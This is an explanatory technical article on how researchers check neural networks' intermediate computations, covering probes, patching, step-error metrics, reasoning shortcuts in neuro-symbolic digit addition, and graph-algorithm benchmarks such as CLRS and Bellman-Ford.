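# Checking the intermediate computations of neural networks

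## What an intermediate check measures

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These lists are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every layer holds one list for each token (a word or part of a word) in the input. The user sees only the last layer's output, and an ordinary test compares that output with the correct answer. An intermediate check also compares the computations in the earlier layers with the correct steps for the task, when those steps are known.

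Adding up a list is about the simplest such task. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the correct running totals are 3, 7 and 12. Suppose researchers can read a running total from each of two models after every number. Model A's totals are 5, 10 and 12, and model B's are 3, 7 and 11. Model A reaches the right answer after two wrong totals, while model B gets the first two totals right but its answer is off by one.

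The running totals are *intermediate values*, quantities that a task or a named algorithm produces between input and answer. The correct sequence 3, 7, 12 is the *reference trace*. *Final-output error* is the distance between the model's answer and the correct one, so it is 0 for A and 1 for B. *Step error* is the distance between the model's intermediate values and the reference trace. Averaged over the three steps, the absolute error is (2 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1.67 for A and (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33 for B, so B is better by step error even though A is better by final-output error.

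A reference trace always belongs to a particular algorithm, though. Adding the same list from right to left gives 5, 9, 12. Against that trace, model A has a step error of 0.33 and model B has 1.67, the reverse of their earlier errors, although neither model has changed. *Faithful execution* means that a network's internal steps match those of a stated algorithm, so the term is meaningless unless the algorithm is specified. Model A may be a poor left-to-right adder or a fairly good right-to-left one, and three numbers are not enough to tell which.

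### Getting at a hidden value

In the example, the totals could be read directly. In a real network, they are somewhere among hundreds or thousands of activations, if they exist at all. Researchers look for them with a decoder, a probe or an intervention. These methods support different claims: that the network computed a value, that the value can be read from the network, and that the network uses it.

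A decoder is a small extra network trained alongside the main one. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained graph neural networks, which pass messages along the edges of a graph, to imitate algorithms such as breadth-first search. After every step, a decoder predicted the value the algorithm would hold for each node from that node's activations, and training penalised wrong values at every step (later work calls this hint supervision). The penalty trains the network and decoder together, so correct values on new inputs are good evidence that the two together computed them, but they don't show how much of the computation the decoder did. Veličković and colleagues used linear decoders, which can only weight and add activations, and this left most of the computing to the main network.

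A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations, without altering the network. For a number such as a running total the simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat{s} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, and researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on examples with known totals. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model.

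A successful probe shows that a value can be read from the activations, but the network may not have computed that value. If the activations hold the 3 and the 4 separately, a linear probe with a weight of 1 on each will output 7, and the probe itself does the addition. Alain and Bengio saw a related effect with handwritten digits, where the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network with random weights. Since the layers can't add information about the digit that the image lacked, they only change how easily a simple probe can extract it.

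Using a probe to argue that a network *computed* something requires a comparison. The same kind of probe should do clearly better at a later layer than on the raw input, and better than on an untrained copy of the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The drop suggests computation, although the last probe also had eight times as many features. Researchers have since developed control tasks for catching misleading probes. A review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), classes readability as a correlational claim, which leaves open whether the model depends on the information.

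To find out whether it does, researchers use an *intervention*, which means changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. In *patching*, or an *interchange intervention*, the replacement comes from a run on another input. For example, researchers can run the adding network on 6, 4, 5 and save the activations that seem to hold the second total, 10. They then put these in place of the 7 during a run on 3, 4, 5. If the network uses that total, it will output 15. If it still outputs 12, either the output did not depend on the 7 or the network held another copy of it elsewhere.

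How accurately a probe can read a value from a network's activations can differ from how much those activations affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing those activations did not affect the answer, plausibly because the network had already moved the count to the position that produces the output.

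Language models show something similar when they reason in text. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an exploratory experiment that swapped hidden states between two points in one chain of reasoning, each just before the model named a different candidate answer. The swap strongly affected which candidate the model named next, but the eventual answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. An earlier test, which pushed activations in a direction taken from the probe, failed a check that the push could change the answer, so the paper draws no conclusion from it. Without such a check, a null result may only mean that the intervention was too weak.

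*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into many sparse features and ranks them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped the output far more often than removing an equal number that ranked high only by probe weight.

Patching can also give a positive result. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports a test on a two-layer model that wrote a rationale and then a claim. The claim followed the patched-in rationale activations in 73–89% of cases for versions with consistency training, and in 31% without it. The test used only 64 pairs of inputs per version, but the gap is wide. Showing that a network follows one particular algorithm requires such a test for every variable in the algorithm, and the work needed to certify a whole mechanism grows quickly.

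### Scoring a trace

Once the values are out, somebody has to turn them into a score. Write $s_{i,t}$ for the correct value at step $t$ on test input $i$, and $\hat{s}_{i,t}$ for the model's value, with $N$ inputs and $T$ steps. Per-step accuracy is the share of inputs on which step $t$ is exactly right:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{s}_{i,t} = s_{i,t}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Mean-step accuracy averages this over the run, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t$. Last-step accuracy is just $a_T$, the accuracy of the answer. Exact match is stricter and counts a run only if every step in it is right:

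$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{s}_{i,t} = s_{i,t}]$$

For quantities such as distances, where a near miss beats a wild one, researchers use mean squared error or R², the share of the quantity's variance that the prediction accounts for:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}(\hat{s}_{i,t}-s_{i,t})^2 \qquad R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,t}(\hat{s}_{i,t}-s_{i,t})^2}{\sum_{i,t}(s_{i,t}-\bar{s})^2}$$

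where $\bar{s}$ is the average correct value. A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and always guessing the average has an R² of 0. The two adding models score as follows against the left-to-right trace.

| Measure | Model A (5, 10, 12) | Model B (3, 7, 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-step accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Mean-step accuracy | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.67 | 0.33 |
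| Mean squared error | 4.33 | 0.33 |
| R² | 0.68 | 0.98 |

R² can be misleadingly high when the values grow along the run, as running totals do. For example, a rule that outputs four times the number of steps so far, regardless of the inputs, gives 4, 8, 12, which has an R² of 0.95 here and even the right final answer. That rule is a *shortcut*, a way of reaching correct outputs on the tested inputs without the intended intermediate steps. Computing R² separately at each step, across many inputs, would expose it. A high R² from a fitted probe means that the activations track the value, but possibly with a constant shift or rescaling, because the probe's slope and intercept absorb such differences.

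Veličković and colleagues proposed reporting mean-step and last-step accuracy together, and acknowledged that both have flaws. Last-step accuracy doesn't measure whether the network followed the algorithm. Mean-step accuracy rises if the run goes on too long, because a finished algorithm keeps repeating its final values and those extra steps are easy to predict. The researchers also plotted accuracy at each step. If a network guesses the final state from the start, its curve starts low and climbs.

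### Where each step starts

A step takes the previous state and produces the next one, so its score depends on which previous state the model started from. In *teacher-forced evaluation*, the tester supplies the correct previous state at each step. The adding model gets 7 and the new number 5, and should return 12, even if it added the earlier numbers wrongly. In *free-running evaluation*, the model continues from its own previous states to the end, so one early mistake can put it in a situation unlike anything in its training data. *ROTE* (Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari, 2026), a benchmark on memorising symbol sequences, describes teacher forcing as a test of the local rule and free running as a test of whether that rule stays stable when the model's outputs become its inputs.

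The two modes can rank models differently. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which reproduces a learned model of a robot's movements, compares a version trained with teacher forcing to one trained on its own multi-step predictions. The teacher-forced version was slightly better at predicting one step ahead. The other version was better at every longer horizon tested, and its relative advantage kept growing, up to 368 steps. The comparison uses four test trajectories and three training runs, but the trend is steady.

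A third way of scoring falls between these. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a running-total task in which the prompt held a dictionary assigning each of many five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. Each turn named a word, and the model had to add its number to the total. The paper's step accuracy counts an update as correct if the change from the model's own previous total is right, even when that total was wrong. Under this rule, a model that gives 5, 9, 14 for our list has made one wrong update and two correct ones, whereas a comparison with the reference trace marks all three totals wrong. Model A does worse than before, since it added 5, 5 and 2 instead of 3, 4 and 5 and none of its updates is correct.

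Sinha and colleagues also measured how a model's own mistakes affect its later accuracy. They edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong, then tested turn 100. With an entirely correct history, which amounts to teacher forcing, the largest models they tried were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose, except in models trained to reason before answering. For the other models, a teacher-forced score therefore overstates the accuracy of each step in a real run.

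### From step errors to the final answer

Suppose a model gets each step wrong 2% of the time, and that the errors are independent. A 50-step trace is then entirely correct with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36. Sinha and colleagues solve the same formula for the length at which the probability of success falls to one half, which is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ for a step accuracy of $p$. This length is about 35 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so a one-point gain that looks small on a one-step test about doubles the length of trace the model can complete half the time.

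Independence is a convenience here. Chen and colleagues give a version that needs no such assumption. If $\epsilon_t$ is the chance of an error at step $t$ given that all earlier steps were right, then

$$P(\text{whole trace correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\epsilon_t)$$

This holds exactly for the whole trace, but the final answer can be right even when the trace is wrong. If each slip in the 50-step sum is equally likely to be one too high or one too low, the slips cancel in about a tenth of all runs, and the final total is correct with probability 0.46 rather than 0.36. In other tasks, a later step can erase an error. For example, a network that tracks the largest number so far may store a 2 where it should have stored a 3, but when a 5 arrives, it replaces the wrong value.

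Whether errors cancel, fade or grow depends on how later steps transform them. For linear models, *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026), a paper on predicting physical motion, states that the error at the end of a free run is exactly the sum of the one-step errors, each transformed by every later step. These transformed errors can reinforce or cancel one another, so the final error doesn't necessarily grow with the length of the run. In a running total, later steps leave earlier errors unchanged, so the final error is the sum of the one-step errors. Model A's errors of +2, +1 and −3 therefore cancel.

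### A local gain that did not reach the output

*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures step error and final error on the same trained networks. The networks are mixture-of-experts transformers, in which a router sends each token to one of several small sub-networks called experts. Each layer can have its own experts, or all the layers can share one set. Sharing pools what the layers learn from the data, which should help when data is scarce. The paper tests whether more accurate individual steps also lead to more accurate answers.

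The task was a chain of simple operations on the numbers 0 to 30, with arithmetic that wraps around at 31. Each step replaced the current number $s$ with $s+1$, $s+7$, $2s$ or $3s+5$. The input named the operations, and the network predicted the number after each one. All the networks had four layers. One design had four experts in each layer, another had four experts shared by all the layers, and a third had one ordinary sub-network per layer instead of experts. Step error was measured with the correct previous numbers supplied, and final error was measured after the network ran through eight operations on its own predictions. Each trained network was tested on 32,768 traces, and the training was repeated with ten random seeds.

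With only 64 training traces, sharing lowered the teacher-forced step error in all ten seeds, by 3.5 to 7.7 percentage points. The final-output error of the two designs differed by less than 0.2 points in every seed, sometimes in favour of one and sometimes of the other. The averages for this and two larger training sets were:

| Training traces | Separate experts, step / final error | Shared experts, step / final error | No experts, step / final error |
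|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 76.8% / 96.8% | 71.3% / 96.8% | 65.0% / 96.8% |
| 96 | 37.4% / 91.3% | 36.3% / 92.6% | 15.8% / 69.0% |
| 128 | 10.5% / 54.8% | 11.0% / 52.9% | 1.1% / 8.5% |

In the first row, all three designs are wrong about as often as someone who picks a number from 0 to 30 at random, which is 30 times in 31, or 96.8% of the time. If the errors were independent and equally common in free runs, a network that is right on 29% of steps would get eight in a row about five times in 100,000, and one that is right on 23% would do so about once. A correct step also never repairs an earlier error in this task, because each operation sends different numbers to different results, so a wrong number stays wrong until a second error happens to produce the right one. The step gain was real, but the final answers were too close to guessing for it to show. The study's margin of uncertainty on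 each difference was also about 2.4 points, so it could not have detected a small final gain.

Final error also hides differences when training data is plentiful. Nine networks, three of each design, trained on the full 16,384 traces gave one wrong final answer among all their eight-step runs. Between these extremes, final error responds strongly to step error. In the bottom right of the table, a step error of 1.1% becomes a final error of 8.5% after eight steps, nearly eight times as much.

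In the middle row, shared experts have the lower step error and the higher final error, which may be a real reversal. The bottom row shows the opposite pattern. However, results varied widely between seeds, and no single pair of networks showed a statistically supported difference in both directions.

A small artificial program did produce a reversal, in which the coefficient estimates became more accurate on average but the output became less accurate. The program starts at zero and adds a first coefficient, multiplies by −½ and adds a second, then multiplies by −2 and adds a third. Its output is therefore the first coefficient minus twice the second plus the third. The true coefficients are ½, −1 and ½, so the correct output is 3. If a model estimates each coefficient separately, with independent noise of variance 1, the average squared error is 1 per coefficient and 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 at the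 output. Replacing all three estimates with their average removes two thirds of the noise variance and lowers the error per coefficient to 5/6, even though the true coefficients differ. But three equal coefficients cancel in the formula, so the program always outputs 0 and its squared error is 9. In 20,000 simulated runs, Wang and colleagues found that the error fell from 1.01 to 0.84 per coefficient and rose from 6.0 to 9.0 at the output.

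They also tested whether an expert performs the operation that the router seems to assign to it. Correct outputs and correct routing are not enough to establish this. They proved it by constructing a network in which a shared path computes the entire output. The router picks the matching expert every time, but every expert contributes zero, so forcing the network to use a different expert does not change the output.

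The trained networks were less extreme. After one was trained on 64 traces with labels for the router, the router's choices matched the labels perfectly, but forcing a chosen expert in all four layers produced the result of that expert's operation only 37% of the time. Another version, trained directly on forced choices and with the full data, reached 100% on the same test. Forcing the expert in just one layer of that version lowered the figure to 33% on average, where a network unaffected by the forcing would score about 27%. The four layers carried out the operation together rather than through any single expert.

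## Digit images fed to a logical rule

In some systems the intermediate value is an explicit symbol, so researchers don't need a probe to find it. The standard example is visual addition. The input is two images of handwritten digits, a neural network (the recogniser) turns each image into a digit from 0 to 9, and a fixed program adds the digits. Researchers call a system *neuro-symbolic* when it combines a trained network with rules like this. The program receives only the digits, so the answer must depend on them, whereas in a language model researchers have to intervene to establish that. The digits may still be wrong, however. Training data usually gives only the sum, because labelling every symbol is expensive, so training doesn't penalise wrong digits if their sum is right.

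### Output correctness and symbol correctness

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, define the two kinds of correctness separately. Write $f$ for the neural network, $g$ for the step that turns its numerical scores into symbols, and $p$ for the program. For an input $x$, let $o(x)$ be the correct output and $\alpha(x)$ the correct symbols. Then the system is

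$$\text{output correct on } x \text{ if } p(g(f(x))) = o(x), \qquad \text{symbol correct on } x \text{ if } g(f(x)) = \alpha(x).$$

The program is correct if $p(\alpha(x)) = o(x)$ for every input. In that case symbol correctness implies output correctness, because the program receives $\alpha(x)$ and turns it into $o(x)$. The output can also be correct when the symbols are wrong, if the program gives the same output for two different sets of symbols. For example, if the images show a 3 and a 5 and the recogniser returns two 4s, the sum is still 8. If the recogniser is reused with a program that subtracts, the same two 4s give 0 instead of the correct answer, −2.

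Exclusive-or is a more extreme case. This rule takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the recogniser reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, the output is still right for all four possible inputs, because inverting both bits doesn't change whether they differ. More data therefore can't correct the error.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, counts the wrong readings that fit this rule. The inputs 00 and 11 both give 0, so a recogniser that reads both images together can read each of these inputs as either 00 or 11 without changing the output. The same is true of 01 and 10, which both give 1. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings with perfect outputs, 15 of them wrong. If a single recogniser reads each image separately, the only wrong reading left is the inversion. Researchers call a reading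 that gives correct outputs from wrong symbols a *reasoning shortcut*.

### When the sums determine the digits

Addition looks just as ambiguous at first. Nine ordered pairs of digits sum to 8, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0. A recogniser that sees both images could map each of these pairs to any of the nine without changing the sum, which allows 9⁹ mappings, or about 387 million.

Suppose a recogniser is consistent, meaning that it reads each image separately and gives every image of the digit $d$ the same reading, $h(d)$. If the training data covers all pairs of digits and every sum is right, every reading must be right too. Each correct sum gives an equation, $h(a) + h(b) = a + b$. The pair 0 + 0 gives $h(0) = 0$, and the pairs 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and so on then give the correct value for every other digit.

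With fewer pairs, the recogniser can again misread some digits and still get every training sum right. Let $e(d) = h(d) - d$ be the error on digit $d$. A training pair only requires $e(a) + e(b) = 0$, so a reading that is too high for one digit can be balanced by one that is too low for its partner. The benchmark MNIST-Half, named after the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, trains on 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums force 0 and 1 to be read correctly. The other two require only that $e(3) = e(4) = -e(2)$. If the recogniser can return only the digits 0 to 4, $e(2)$ can be 0, 1 or 2, which gives three possible mappings. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) gives the same count for this task. In one wrong mapping, 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 3. All four training sums are right,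 but an image of 3 next to an image of 4 gives 5 instead of 7. Adding 2 + 2 to the training data would rule out both wrong mappings.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. One source is groups of symbols that never occur together, such as 0 and 1 in one group and 2, 3 and 4 in another. Another is arithmetic that wraps around. If the program returns only the last digit of the sum, a recogniser can read every digit five places too high, wrapping from 9 to 0, and the total changes by a multiple of 10. All hundred pairs then give the right output even though all ten digits are misread. Inverting bits under exclusive-or works the same way, with two digits instead of ten.

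The rule, the training pairs and the design of the recogniser determine whether correct outputs guarantee correct symbols, and researchers can often work this out before training. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task has and a logic-based procedure that checks whether it has any. Both require information about which combinations of symbols the training data contains.

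### What trained networks learn

A task may allow shortcuts that training rarely finds. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested how often training finds them with three neuro-symbolic methods. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all symbol combinations that yield an output. Semantic loss penalises a network for symbols and outputs that break the rule. Logic tensor networks do something similar, using degrees of truth instead of true and false.

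The first test was digit addition with every pair of digits in the training data. The researchers trained networks with each method until 30 had a nearly perfect fit. When the recogniser took in both digits at once, 97% of the DeepProbLog networks, 83% of the semantic-loss networks and all of the logic tensor networks learned a shortcut. None of the networks learned one when the recogniser had to process the digits separately.

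That result covers only runs that reached a good fit, and training can also get stuck before that. Bembenek and Murray trained visual addition from 100 random starting points with each of three other methods. With two of the methods, 7 and 6 of the runs ended with output accuracy at least 30 percentage points above symbol accuracy. In these failed runs, the recogniser labelled images of a digit sometimes too high and sometimes too low by the same amount, and the errors cancelled in about half of the sums. The third method had no such failures, but it failed in 10 of 100 runs on data made only of sums of identical digits, such as 4 + 4, even though those runs started from a good recogniser. Such sums would fully determine the labels if the recogniser gave all images of a digit the same label. But this method guesses digits that fit the sum and trains the recogniser on its guess, so the recogniser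 could learn to label two images of a 4 as a 3 and a 5.

The largest gaps between output and symbol scores appeared when the training data left out most digit pairs. MNIST-EvenOdd uses 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Marconato and colleagues made all the networks in this test process each digit separately, and they tried three additions to the training. A reconstruction penalty requires the network to redraw the image from its symbol and some information about handwriting style. An entropy penalty pushes it to use all ten digits equally often. The third addition gives it the correct label for every 4 and 9. The table gives F1 scores for the outputs and then for the symbols. An F1 score combines missed digits and false detections into one number from 0 to 100.

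| Added to training | DeepProbLog, output / symbol | Semantic loss, output / symbol | Logic tensor networks, output / symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

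Random guessing would give a symbol score of about 10. The scores near zero in the first row therefore come from networks that systematically misread almost every digit in a way that keeps the sums right. In the last row, semantic loss has the best output score and the worst symbol score. This is probably because a separate neural layer produces its outputs, so they don't have to pass through the symbols.

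Real images show a smaller gap in the same direction. In BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes, the system chooses among four actions based on 21 yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is a red light or an obstacle. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the facts. Training it on labelled facts raised the fact score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so anyone comparing only action scores would choose the version that scores worse on the facts.

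The rule explains much of this. In a simplified version with three facts, the car may go only if the light is green, there is no red light and there is no pedestrian. The other seven combinations all mean "stop", so an unrestricted recogniser can mistake any of them for any other and still give the right decision. This allows 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 wrong readings, including one that takes pedestrians for red lights. Marconato and colleagues point out in the overview that this error is harmless under the original rule but dangerous in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance could then drive on when a pedestrian is in the way.

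### Repairs

Processing each object separately is the easiest fix when the input splits cleanly into objects. It removed the shortcuts from full digit addition, but it cannot make up for missing pairs or remove the inverted bits under XOR. In street scenes, the system first has to find the objects, which adds more errors.

Training on a second task adds equations that the network's reading of the digits must satisfy. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on only three pairs of digits. Symbol scores for all three methods were essentially zero with addition alone, 38 to 78 with multiplication alone, and 98 to 100 with both. The sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers, though not their order. The later overview gives 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 as a case where training on the products as well as the sums leaves only the correct reading, but swapping 4 with 5 changes neither the sum nor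 the product. The training data also needs a pair that distinguishes the two digits, such as 5 + 5.

Labels for the symbols are the most direct repair, and a few can be enough if the network uses them well. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave the network one labelled image of each digit. Their recogniser compares a new image's activations with those of the labelled examples and favours the nearest digit. On MNIST-EvenOdd this raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 4 to 96. Pretraining an ordinary recogniser on the same images, with more than 150 altered copies added, reached only 55. The method depends on images of the same symbol having similar activations, which is plausible for digits and much less so for traffic. On the driving scenes, 126 labelled images raised the score from 8 to 16. (The starting point of 8, against 39 in the earlier study, suggests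 that the two studies' scores for this task are not comparable.)

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) relies more on the rules. It adds expert rules about the hidden symbols, for example that a light is not red and green at once. Breaking a rule makes a combination less likely but doesn't exclude it, because a mistaken hard rule could exclude the correct combination. Song and Hoehndorf found gains only where the rules resolved an ambiguity that the outputs left open. They also show mathematically that once the recogniser is completely certain, a shortcut with correct outputs gets the same training score as the correct reading, so the rules can steer training only before that point.

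Takemura and Inoue tie each output of the recogniser to one definite statement in the logic program, and report far fewer shortcuts than with methods that spread probability over many combinations. But in their version of MNIST-Half, the rule for a sum of 5 requires the first image to be a 2 and the second a 3. This amounts to giving the network the symbol labels, so the test gives little evidence of how the method would perform on tasks where nobody can write such a rule.

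### Checking without symbol labels

Measuring symbol accuracy requires test images labeled with the correct symbols, and outside of digit datasets these labels are often missing or poor. In the driving data, the annotators had marked many of the facts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present, and training on those labels did not correct the symbols for that action.

Without labels for the symbols, researchers can train several networks to high output accuracy and compare the symbols they assign. If two networks assign different symbols to an image, at least one is wrong, but if they match, both may be using the same shortcut. A single network's confidence is less useful, because networks tend to give high probability to wrong symbols. Many designs also can't represent the uncertainty correctly. Suppose the bits are 1 and 0 and the rule is exclusive-or. The output fits both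 "1, 0" and "0, 1", so the recogniser should give each pair a probability of one half. If it has to treat the bits as independent, it instead gives a quarter to each of the four possible pairs, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", which produce the wrong output. Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend groups of networks trained to disagree wherever the data allows, or models that can represent dependencies between symbols.

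Correct digit labels show that a network meets Bembenek and Murray's definitions only on the images tested, because both definitions apply to one input at a time. A recogniser that takes in two digits at once may classify every training pair of MNIST-Half correctly and still misclassify a 3 when it first appears beside a 4. Processing the images separately removes this risk, but the recogniser can still misclassify digits in an unfamiliar style of handwriting.

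## Graph search and shortest paths

An algorithm that searches a graph has many intermediate stages, each dependent on the one before, whereas digit addition has only one, the pair of digits. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, like towns connected by roads, and each edge can have a weight, like the length of a road. Textbook algorithms specify what every node should hold after every step, so researchers can produce a complete reference trace for a graph of any size. They have used such traces to find networks that give nearly perfect answers but seem to depart from the algorithm early in the run. They have also proved that networks of a suitable design must carry out one algorithm, Bellman-Ford, if their training loss is low enough.

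### Three algorithms on one graph

*Breadth-first search* (BFS) starts from a source node and visits all its neighbours, then all of their unvisited neighbours, and so on outwards. *Depth-first search* (DFS) follows a single path as far as possible, then backs up to the last node that still has an unvisited neighbour. Both ignore edge weights. *Bellman-Ford* finds the shortest distance from the source to every node. It starts with 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else, and each round updates every node by the rule

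$$d_v^{(k)} = \min_{u \in N(v)} \left( d_u^{(k-1)} + w_{uv} \right)$$

Here $d_v^{(k)}$ is the distance of node $v$ after round $k$, and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The set $N(v)$ contains the neighbours of $v$ and $v$ itself, with $w_{vv} = 0$, so a node keeps its old distance unless a route through a neighbour is shorter.

The example graph has four nodes, A, B, C and D, with A as the source. The edges are A–B with weight 4, A–C with 1, B–C with 2, B–D with 1 and C–D with 5. The reference trace is the table of distances after each round. The letter in brackets is the node's *predecessor*, the neighbour just before it on the best route found so far.

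| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 (A) | 1 (A) | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 (C) | 1 (A) | 5 (B) |
| 3 | 0 | 3 (C) | 1 (A) | 4 (B) |

In round 2, B gets a shorter route through C, because 1 + 2 is less than 4. In the same round, D gets its first finite distance, 4 + 1 = 5, from B's old distance of 4. In round 3, B's new distance of 3 lowers D's distance to 3 + 1 = 4. Round 4 changes nothing. Following the predecessors back from D gives the shortest path, A–C–B–D.

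After round 2, all the predecessors are correct but D's distance is still wrong, so a network that stopped there would pass a test that checks only predecessors.

BFS on this graph reaches B and C in its first step and D in its second. Bellman-Ford first gives these nodes finite distances in the same rounds. If DFS takes neighbours in alphabetical order, it goes from A to B to C to D, one node at a time.

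Even a single algorithm can have more than one correct trace. The pseudocode in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) updates the nodes one after another and uses each new distance immediately. On the example graph, the distances are then 0, 4, 1, 5 after the first round and 0, 3, 1, 4 after the second, so the algorithm finishes a round early. Scoring this version against the table above would mark its value for D wrong in both rounds, even though it implements Bellman-Ford correctly.

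### Message passing and the CLRS benchmark

A message-passing graph network has nearly the same structure as Bellman-Ford. Every node holds a list of activations. In each layer, a small network computes a message from each neighbour's activations and the weight of the connecting edge. The node combines its messages with an operation such as the sum, maximum or minimum, and a second small network computes its new activations. With the minimum, one layer is

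$$h_v^{(\ell)} = f_{\text{up}}\Big(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{msg}}\big(h_u^{(\ell-1)}, w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

If $f_{\text{msg}}$ adds its two inputs and $f_{\text{up}}$ returns the minimum unchanged, the computation is exactly one round of Bellman-Ford. Because every node uses the same two functions, a network trained on small graphs also runs on large ones. But training may produce other functions that happen to fit the small graphs.

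The standard test for such networks is the CLRS benchmark, named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) implements 30 algorithms from the book and records their inputs, outputs and intermediate states, which are called *hints*. For Bellman-Ford, the hints include the current distances and predecessors. Where a network could do several steps of the pseudocode at once, the hints omit the states between those steps, so they follow a parallel version of the algorithm.

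At each step, encoders turn the inputs and the current hints into activations, the graph network does a round of message passing, and decoders predict the next hints. After the last step, a decoder predicts the output. In outline, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}(\hat{y}, y) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}(\hat{s}_t, s_t)$$

where $y$ is the correct output, $s_t$ the correct hints at step $t$, and the hats mark the network's predictions. As *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) explains, the output loss measures whether the answer is correct and the hint losses measure agreement with the reference execution. During training, the correct hints replace the network's own at each step with probability 0.5. In the test, the network runs freely on its own hints, although the benchmark still supplies the number of steps.

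The training graphs have 16 nodes and the test graphs 64, so a network can't do well just by memorising patterns that depend on graph size. But the reported score covers only the output. For BFS, DFS and Bellman-Ford, the output is the predecessor of every node, and the score is roughly the percentage of predecessors that match the reference. Veličković and colleagues excluded numerical outputs because networks represent numbers in different ways, which makes scores hard to compare. Path lengths therefore appear only as hints. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) counts a Bellman-Ford solution as correct only if every distance matches the reference. This is far stricter, since a network with 87% of its predecessors right still has eight or nine wrong in an average 64-node graph.

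Training a network on hints should push it towards the algorithm, but early evidence that this improved the output was mixed. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) found that hints mostly lowered accuracy on test data unlike the training data. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) reported that models trained without hints were competitive with the best hint-trained models of the time. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) later got networks to reproduce the reference runs of several algorithms exactly by restricting the networks to a finite set of predefined states.

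### Compiling an algorithm into weights

When a trained network produces wrong hints, its architecture may be unable to produce the right ones, or training may have failed to find weights that do. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) separated these possibilities using *neural compilation*, which calculates a network's weights directly from an algorithm, without training. The compiled network executes the algorithm exactly and has the same general architecture as the trained networks, so the researchers could compare weights, activations and behaviour between the two.

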